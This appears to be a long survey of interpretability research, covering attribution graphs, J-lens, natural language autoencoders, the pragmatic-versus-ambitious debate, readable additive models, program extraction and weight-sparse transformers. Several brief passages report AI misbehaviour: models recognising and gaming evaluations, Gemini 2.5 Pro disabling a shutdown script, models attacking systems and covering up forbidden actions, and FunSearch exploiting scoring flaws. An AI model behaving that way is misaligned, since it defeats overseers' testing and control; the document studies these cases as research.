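In one case, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features representing the sound at the end of "grab it" had helped activate both. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features contributed to the last word and to earlier words in the line. For instance, they made "like" more probable, which sets up a comparison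 that can end with an animal.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated features for "green" there, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and still made sense. This is strong evidence that the model had chosen the line's last word in advance. Such evidence would be hard to get from the text alone, because a good rhyme reads the same whether or not it was planned.

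The account still has gaps. Step 1 holds the attention shares fixed, so the graph shows what information the heads moved but not why they moved it from those positions. The error terms in step 2 make the totals correct without explaining anything, so any important step that runs through them is left unexplained. The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues found the method's account satisfying. Anthropic has said that working through a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

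### Taking the weights apart

All of these methods describe activations. A newer approach decomposes the weights instead. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which came out in January 2025, writes the network's full list of weights as a sum:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

It trains the components θ_c to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights. The network should need only a few of them for any given input. And each should be simple, meaning it involves few directions in the network.

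In the pentagon network, the natural components are the five columns of W, one for each feature. With the lengthened directions and the bias of −0.45, the network gives the same output for feature 1 alone with or without the other four columns, so one column completely explains that input. APD recovered components like these in toy models where the researchers already knew the right answer.

APD is expensive, because every component is as large as the network itself, and it is sensitive to its settings. Its successor of June 2025, *stochastic parameter decomposition* (SPD), splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces:

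W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v_c) and writes one direction to its output (u_c). A small extra network estimates each piece's importance for the current input as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with g_c = 1 therefore always stays in full, while all the pieces with g_c = 0 are scaled down together by random amounts, so the network has to work without them. A further penalty lowers the importances, so that training keeps only the pieces that matter.

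One advantage of weight decomposition over autoencoders is that the pieces add up to the original network. Researchers can treat any remainder as one more piece, so in principle the description leaves nothing out. But it is hard to know whether the pieces are the right ones. Random removal tests typical combinations of pieces, but some rare combination might still change the output, and a piece that was never important on the training text could matter on an unusual prompt. Researchers also still have to work out what each piece does. The original experiments on both methods used toy networks, so they show that the idea can recover a known mechanism, but not how well it would find an unknown one in a large model.

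### Turning activations into words

Some of the main findings of 2026 come from methods that explain less of the network but give the result in ordinary words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

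A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer changes when each number in an earlier layer changes slightly. If h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the lens for that layer is an average over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual unembedding, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. An activation might lead to a word in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, so researchers average over many prompts to keep only the general tendency.

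In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top readings were "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. The model wrote none of these words. In the last few layers, the top reading switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

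Each token has its own J-lens direction. The *J-space* consists of the vectors formed by combining a small number of these directions, typically up to 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To find out what the J-space does, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's internal vector for each item into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it.

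| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens directions | 88% of trials |
| The part of the vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so its stronger effect didn't come from a larger change. When they swapped the part outside the J-space while holding the relevant J-space readings at their original values, the swap's effect fell to zero. The J-space therefore seems to control which concepts the model can report.

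The J-space doesn't capture everything the model is doing. With it suppressed, the model still writes fluently and makes many simple inferences, though it struggles with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, the model correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens's readings. It did appear when the researchers showed the model the same passage and asked when the events took place. The model used the tense both times, but the lens revealed this only the second time. The J-lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version called the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It picks up the intermediate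 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

(The "global workspace" of the title is a theory from neuroscience, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether models experience anything.)

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into sentences. They make two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The pair is in effect an autoencoder that encodes each activation as English text instead of a list of feature strengths.

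The descriptions are far easier to use than a list of numbered features, and they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they pointed to cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, the training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, and a description can help the second copy rebuild the vector even if parts of it are invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

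### Google DeepMind gives up on the whole

Many researchers had hoped that methods like these would gradually combine into a complete account of a network. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from this goal of complete reverse engineering to *pragmatic interpretability*. This means choosing a concrete safety problem, finding a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first.

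Their motivating example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique, even though researchers had worked on them for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

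The team's own experience with autoencoders had been similar. It spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' reconstruction error, then found it couldn't say how useful a lower error was. It learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also performed poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They did help researchers discover things they hadn't known to look for, such as features that represent whether the model knows facts about a person. The team concluded that the method was useful, but not enough to justify the effort going into it.

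Sometimes the simplest method did not require looking inside the network. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script in the middle of a maths task, it seemed to be trying to preserve itself. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by having to both finish the task and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

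Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious goal could be reached with more time. They also concede that curiosity-driven science may produce rare, large breakthroughs that their approach would miss, and say some researchers should pursue it. Nanda personally is more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, sums up Nanda's position by saying that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

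### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, has argued for continuing with full reverse engineering. Gao compares current practice to debugging a program by inserting print statements. Each one gives a little information, from which the programmer builds a picture that may be wrong. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals at once that several assumptions were mistaken. Gao thinks a real understanding of mechanisms would do the same for questions such as whether a model is scheming, where several explanations can fit the same outward behaviour.

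Gao's second argument is that the systems that matter most may look quite different from today's, and a technique that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a technique works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

The third argument answers the complaint that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Gao says that there are plenty of measures and that existing methods score far below the maximum on them. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now and move to stricter ones as methods improve. Gao's own team works on training networks with few connections, and Gao sees explaining a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's small model of 2018, as a possible next step.

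The print-statement comparison is only partly persuasive, because a debugger works on a program that someone wrote in units that mean something to people. A debugger for a neural network would have to come with those units, and nobody has managed to find them. The argument about measures is stronger. It shows that researchers can tell whether they are improving, though not that a complete explanation is achievable.

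### How long would the explanation be?

In a reply to Gao, one critic questions whether full understanding is possible even in principle. The world is very detailed, large models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. It might be enough to look up the relevant part of the explanation when a question comes up, as people do with an encyclopaedia, but to be certain of an answer about one part of a model, a person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model interferes with it. The critic used to hope that good approximate arguments could get around this, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the model's eventual answer. The critic adds that if the ambitious camp settles for partial understanding that is merely more reliable, it isn't clear how its goal differs from the pragmatic one.

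There is a mathematical reason to expect long explanations. Most long strings of bits have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits. A trained network isn't a random string, and parts of it should compress well. If a model has learned a rule of grammar, a sentence or two might replace a great many weights. Facts are harder to shorten, because an explanation that predicts what birth year a model will give for a minor poet has to include the year the model has stored, whether it is right or wrong.

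Qwen3-32B, the open model in which Cammarata studied neurons, takes up about 64 gigabytes. An explanation a hundredth that size would be around 100 million words long, and a person reading eight hours a day would need roughly two and a half years to finish it. The leading commercial models may well be much larger.

The ambitious goal still has value, because much of that text would be facts, and people mostly want to understand the machinery that uses them. A complete account of the mechanism that determines whether a model deceives someone might be short, even if an account of all its stored facts about poets would be long. Researchers don't yet know whether models separate machinery from facts so neatly. A mathematician in the same discussion suggested that each kind of input might have its own good explanation while no single explanation covers them all. The evidence from attribution graphs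 doesn't rule this out, since each graph covers one prompt.

In practice, the two camps' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Gao's critic wants most of the ambitious research to continue, and Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome any complicated method that beats simple ones on a task that matters. The camps disagree about how long to fund work that hasn't yet produced such a method.

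### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. In 2025 Amodei described the aim as something like a very accurate MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's focus had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to fully understand neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. The J-lens is an example of the second kind of work, because it identifies concepts that a model can report but does not explain the circuits that produced them.

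The reasons are more about urgency than any proof that the old goal was impossible. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can rely less on reading what the models write and need ways to monitor activations. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. After an incident like that, investigators want to know within weeks what the model represented internally when it acted. A method that takes hours per short prompt and fails on most prompts is badly suited to that job, even if it might lead to something useful in ten years.

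Some of the industry is still interested in complete explanations despite the change. Less than two months earlier, Cammarata wrote that the outlook for reverse engineering may be far better than the field had feared, because researchers can study neurons directly and let AI agents run the experiments. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. If agents can do in minutes what takes a person hours, the effort each explanation requires would matter much less. People would then have to decide how far to trust an explanation that one AI system wrote about another and that is too long for a person to read.

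## Can machines learn formulas, rules or programs instead of networks?

Explanations of trained networks are always somewhat incomplete, so some researchers instead train systems whose learned form people can read directly. Statisticians have done this for decades with curves and rules, and researchers now do it with computer programs too. This works very well for some kinds of data and badly for others, including language.

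### What reading a model can catch

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger.

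The networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The project instead chose logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, even though it was less accurate.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 of these patients with a generalised additive model, the kind that adds up one learned curve per input. They also used an extended version with terms for pairs of inputs:

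F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

A person can look at each pair term as a heat map. F(x) is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so adding to it multiplies the odds. The curve for age rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those over 85, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The 46 inputs form 1,035 possible pairs, but the training procedure kept only ten, so a doctor could look through all 56 terms.

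The readable models were also the most accurate of those tested. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The pairwise model scored 0.858 and the plain additive model 0.854. Two methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a term anyone could see. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Whoever compiled them had entered normal heart rates as zero. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics in those records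 got the same intensive care. A repaired model would probably score slightly worse on those records.

An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the asthma column before training could be worse, because the terms for related inputs, such as wheezing, might pick up part of the pattern. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths given the care people actually receive. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

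Reading a model is a limited safeguard because people notice only what looks wrong to them. Doctors questioned the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, but they might not have questioned a false pattern that matched their expectations.

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then explaining them afterwards. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Rudin also argued that opaque models are often unnecessary, because simple models often predict about as well when the data has meaningful columns, as medical and criminal records do, and someone has prepared it carefully.

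One of Rudin's examples is a *rule list*, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies. An algorithm from Rudin's group learned this one from records of defendants in Florida, to predict whether someone would be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
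3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that some US courts use. The list may be unfair, but anyone can see that it uses age and sex, and can argue about whether it should.

Rudin's reason for expecting simple models to exist is the *Rashomon set*, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It consists of all the models in some class whose loss is almost as low as the best:

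R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here L is the loss, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is a small allowance. If luck plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in whether someone is arrested again, no model can predict very well, and many different models perform almost as well as the best one. When the set is large and varied, it is likely to contain a simple model. The pneumonia results are consistent with this, since five quite different methods came within 0.015 of each other.

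A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a simple member, though. The rotated versions of a transformer's residual stream, for example, form an infinite Rashomon set with hardly any readable members. Retraining a language model from a different random start also gives a network that is about as good and just as opaque. Gao and colleagues cite Rudin to support the claim that large-scale models can be both readable and competitive, but Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerned data with meaningful columns.

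### How much accuracy do additive models give up?

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed published comparisons on real-world tables of data and found that the loss in performance from using additive models instead of neural networks is often modest. Additive models were most competitive when there was little data.

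In a larger test in November 2026, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (*Rethinking GA2Ms*) ran a pairwise additive model on 300 datasets from TALENT, a standard benchmark, without tuning its settings for each dataset. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities, and 7th of 32 both at choosing between two categories and at choosing among more. Several opaque methods did better, but in many applications the difference would be too small to matter.

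They also tested the model on unfamiliar data. For each dataset, an algorithm chose a region of the inputs that was hard to predict from the rest, removed it from training and used it as the test. They compared the model with LightGBM, a strong opaque method that adds up many decision trees, and scored both by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Both methods got worse, but the additive model's score fell by less on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Its average advantage was 0.25, but most of this came from two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, and the median advantage was about 0.12. A plausible reason for the advantage is that smooth curves continue sensibly into a gap, while decision trees give flat, stepped predictions there.

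The models that do best on such benchmarks are not always the easiest to read. Dimitriadis and colleagues used every pair of inputs, which would mean over a thousand heat maps for the pneumonia data. Some of their surfaces also had elaborate shapes in regions with no data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms learned by popular methods are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a single smooth bump. On six datasets it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and came close to those with them. (Whether seeing a model's terms helps people make better decisions is a separate question.)

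### Why language and images are different

A column in a table means the same thing in every row. The "age" column always holds an age, so a curve can describe what age contributes to a prediction. But the pixel 200 across and 150 down in a photograph might show a cat's ear in one picture and the sky in the next, so its brightness alone reveals almost nothing about whether there is a cat. Considering pixels in pairs barely helps, and a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has about 500 billion pairs. Text has the same problem, because the fifth word can play a different role in each sentence.

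Pairwise additive models can't capture some patterns. Suppose there are three switches, each on half the time, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are on. Someone who knows the positions of two switches still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer, so a pairwise additive model can do no better than give a probability of 50% every time. A term for all three switches would solve the problem, but the table for a term grows quickly as inputs are added. With ten inputs that have ten possible values each, it has ten billion entries. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models perform worse when such high-order interactions dominate.

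Neural networks avoid this problem by computing more useful quantities from the raw input. An image classifier turns pixels into edges, and edges into ears and wheels. A simple formula may then be enough to classify the image, but the network that detects the ears and wheels is no easier to understand. For example, the image classifiers from Rudin's group compare patches of a picture with patches of training pictures, but an ordinary neural network prepares the patches for comparison. Concept bottlenecks have the same structure, with named concepts in place of the patches.

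### Networks made of curves

*Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, or KANs, try to keep the readable curves while letting inputs interact. An ordinary network has a fixed non-linear function in each neuron and learns the weights on the connections. A KAN learns a curve on every connection, and its nodes only add. With two layers, it computes:

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) )

For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. One node adds x and y, another subtracts y from x, and the network applies a parabola to each result and adds the outputs to get the product. A person who recognised the straight lines and parabolas could read off the formula. An additive model with one curve per input can't multiply two inputs.

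Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that any continuous function on a bounded range can be written in this two-layer form, but some of the curves may be too jagged for any training method to find or any person to interpret. KANs therefore use smooth curves and often more layers. *KAN* (2024), the paper that introduced the modern version, reports that KANs were more accurate and more interpretable than ordinary networks on small scientific problems.

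Critics objected that the comparisons were unfair. When *KAN or MLP* (2024) gave both designs the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation, KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas. Ordinary networks generally did better at language, vision and audio. Even the KANs' advantage on formulas came from their type of curve, called a B-spline, since an ordinary network with B-splines in its neurons did as well or better. Gao and colleagues add that KANs require a lot of computation to train and become unstable as they grow. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that even studies designed to be fair often contradict each other on equations in physics.

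KANs also get harder to read as they grow. A layer that connects a thousand nodes to another thousand has a million curves. A person could look at any one of them but couldn't follow how they all work together.

### Turning weights into code

A program can loop, count and compare, so it can express many things that a short formula can't. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen changed the transformer so that it could be converted into code after training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains the main constraints. The residual stream has a separate slot for each variable, so features can't overlap, and each part of the network reads only selected slots. Training adjusts the probabilities of the possible selections, which are then replaced with definite choices. Programmers can step through the resulting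 code with an ordinary debugger. Friedman and colleagues concede that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive", and that definite choices are harder to train than ordinary weights.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted code from networks that had no such constraints. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory. It works as follows:

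1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs. This uses the same freedom as rotating a residual stream.
3. Collect the memory states. If they form tight clusters, assign each cluster a whole number or a string of bits.
4. Make a table of how each state and input lead to the next state and output, and search for a short formula that reproduces it.
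5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

When a network learned to add binary numbers, its memory states formed four clusters representing two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. If b is the carry from the previous column and c and d are the digits being added, the extracted program correctly sets the next carry to 1 whenever b + c + d > 1. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no finite set of tests could have shown.

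MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples of the same tasks, solved 30 but failed 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do. The benchmark excluded any task that the recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate measures only how often it could extract what a network had learned. MIPS failed when the memory states were noisy, or when the network stored continuous quantities, as it did for finding the most common number in a list.

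Correct code can still be hard for a person to understand. MIPS wrote correct programs for summing the last five numbers both with and without its simplification step. Without the step, the program's variables started at values such as 198 and 483, with updates like "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With it, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

### Successors in 2026

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in a design called the Discrete Transformer. Its attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and each of its small MLPs does arithmetic on two numbers at a time. After training, one procedure identifies what each head copies, and another searches for a formula that matches each MLP.

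One task was to say whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code was full of awkward constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, but it simplified to y = a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the two bits. This formula gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and the method also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't do. On one task, about motion in a magnetic field, accuracy was 2%.

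The Discrete Transformer scored 99% on binary addition, which MIPS had solved completely. It probably fell short because a carry may have to travel through every column, and the model has a fixed number of layers to move it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer. They say they deliberately traded expressive power for interpretability.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for extracting programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations match what a transformer can do. The method translates the whole network into a version of RASP, then removes every part that isn't needed to reproduce the network's answers. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a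 string, the translation had 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough to match the model. The three-line program counts how often each character occurs and chooses the most common one.

The method worked much better on networks that had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues trained models on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to about three times as long. For models that still worked on the longer inputs, extraction succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed for every model that stopped working on them. This makes sense if networks that fail on longer inputs rely on many special cases, like the adder that memorised its answers, because then there is no short program to find.

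However, a program only had to match the network on 90% of inputs to count as a success, so it might miss some of the network's behaviour. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is equivalent to a simple program, because its training data is so varied. It may contain short programs for particular jobs, such as copying, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

### Readable programs by unreadable authors

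Language models can also write the program directly. In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes variations on the best programs so far, an ordinary program scores them, and the highest-scoring ones go into the next round. The FunSearch paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describes the results as usually easier to interpret than bare solutions, because a program describes how to solve the problem. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), researchers read FunSearch's programs for a problem about sets of points, noticed symmetries, and improved the search by considering only symmetric solutions. FunSearch sometimes tried to exploit flaws in the scoring, so a high score didn't always mean a good solution.

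Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch to find programs that predict decisions in experiments where a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. Each program takes in the previous choice and reward, updates a few stored values, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. For all three species studied, the programs predicted behaviour better than the best models scientists had written by hand.

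In a follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues measured the accuracy and complexity of such programs. They first searched for the most accurate programs for five datasets. On average, these predicted choices about as well as neural networks, which no purely symbolic model had done before on data of this kind. But the programs were long and repetitive, and about 13 times as complex as the handwritten models by a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code. The researchers then searched for the simplest program that stayed above a chosen level of accuracy.

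| Program | Estimated effort to understand it | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 100% | Too long and complex to interpret readily |
| Simplified, high accuracy required | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| Simplified, medium accuracy required | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Simplified, lowest accuracy required | 10% | Easy to understand |

Nearly all the programs still beat the handwritten models, and the simplest were on average less complex than those models. In one task, people chose between four buttons that paid between 1 and 100 points. In the traditional model, a person keeps an estimate of each button's value and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. The discovered programs replace the chosen button's value with the latest reward and let the values of the other buttons drift towards the recent average.

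Suppose someone presses the same button twice and gets 80 points, then 40. In the traditional model, the 80 still raises that button's value and encourages the person to press it again. In the new model, the button is worth 40 regardless of what came before, but the earlier 80 has raised the average and made the other buttons more attractive. So the programs predict that an older reward encourages switching. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the original data.

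The researchers first misread the code, taking the rule for the chosen button to be the traditional gradual one. They saw that overwriting the value was enough only after they removed parts of the program and measured the effect. Even short, well-commented code may need this kind of test, called ablation, before people understand which parts matter.

Once finished, such a program runs without the language model that wrote it. Every prediction comes from the code, so the program is interpretable by design. Researchers still don't know how the language model came up with it, or which reasonable alternatives it never tried. This may not matter for a short program, because people can check the code. An accurate program may also work quite differently from the mind it predicts, so *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks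 that human modellers normally make. The same kind of search can also model the behaviour of machines. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares programs fitted to people and to language models playing repeated rock-paper-scissors.

In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the language model only suggests which variables and operations to try, and conventional software searches for a formula and fits the constants. Giving the language model this smaller role makes the search easier to follow, but a long formula would still be hard to understand.

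None of these programs can hold a conversation, and a conversational program would probably be far too long to read. Programmers already rely on programs that no one person has read in full, but those programs have parts with stated purposes that different people can check. A language model might write a long program with such parts too, though someone would have to check that the parts did what their names and comments suggested. People can prove a program correct instead of reading it when they can state exactly what it should do, as they can for binary addition, but nobody knows how to state exactly what a good conversation requires.

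## Does training a language model with few connections make it readable?

A neuron in an ordinary language model connects to thousands of others, so even if its job is clear, it is hard to trace where its input comes from. Researchers at OpenAI therefore tried training language models with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced nearly all of a model's weights to be exactly zero, a constraint known as *weight sparsity*. A zero weight passes nothing on, so it amounts to a missing connection. (The lead author is Leo Gao, who argued for full reverse engineering, and not the Gao of the 2026 survey on intrinsic interpretability.)

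A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few *channels*, the individual numbers in the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training should favour keeping each concept in one place. Sparsity should also remove most *interference weights*, connections that exist only because features overlap, such as the 0.31 link between neighbouring features in the pentagon network.

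### Cutting connections during training

The models have roughly the architecture of GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels. They learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. At each step, the training algorithm updates the weights in the ordinary way, then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained only the weights 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.03, and the algorithm kept two, they would become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. The algorithm keeps updating the weights it set to zero, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight larger than one of those the algorithm had kept.

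Every model starts training with all its connections. The number it may keep falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models finish with about 1 in 1,000 of their weights. Models trained without this gradual reduction performed worse, presumably because there was less time for the useful connections to emerge before the rest were removed.

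The models also have mildly sparse activations. At many points in the network, only the quarter of activations furthest from zero pass through. Adding this to the sparse weights helped a little, but making the activations much sparser worsened the balance between performance and readability.

One part of the model, a table, keeps all its numbers. For each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, it gives a score to each token that might come next. The table has about 4.2 million entries, but a person can look up any of them and know what it means. Because of the table, the model's few connections don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

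### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right quotation mark. In another, it has to work out from a file's name whether a program will read the file or write to it.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into *nodes*. A node is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets an on-off switch m_i, and a second round of training adjusts the switches to minimise

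task loss + λ Σ m_i

while the model's weights stay as they are. The second term penalises every node left on. A node that is off doesn't disappear, but stays frozen at its average activation over the training data. Since an on-off switch has no slope for training to follow, the algorithm borrows the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. The procedure, called *pruning*, looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

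The switches have the same settings for every prompt in a task, so the resulting circuit should explain the whole task, while an attribution graph explains one prompt. The circuit also consists of the model's own parts, without a transcoder.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit, which OpenAI tested by deleting it and by deleting everything else, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works like this:

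1. When the model reads an opening quotation mark, the embedding activates one channel for a double mark and a different one for a single mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer take over. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe one as responding to double marks and the other to single marks. Call their outputs D and S. The neurons write to two more channels, one of which holds roughly D + S and the other D − S. The first is positive after either mark, so it shows that there is a quotation mark here. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
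3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first channel to decide where to look. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening mark and skips the text in between. It copies the second channel from there to the current position.
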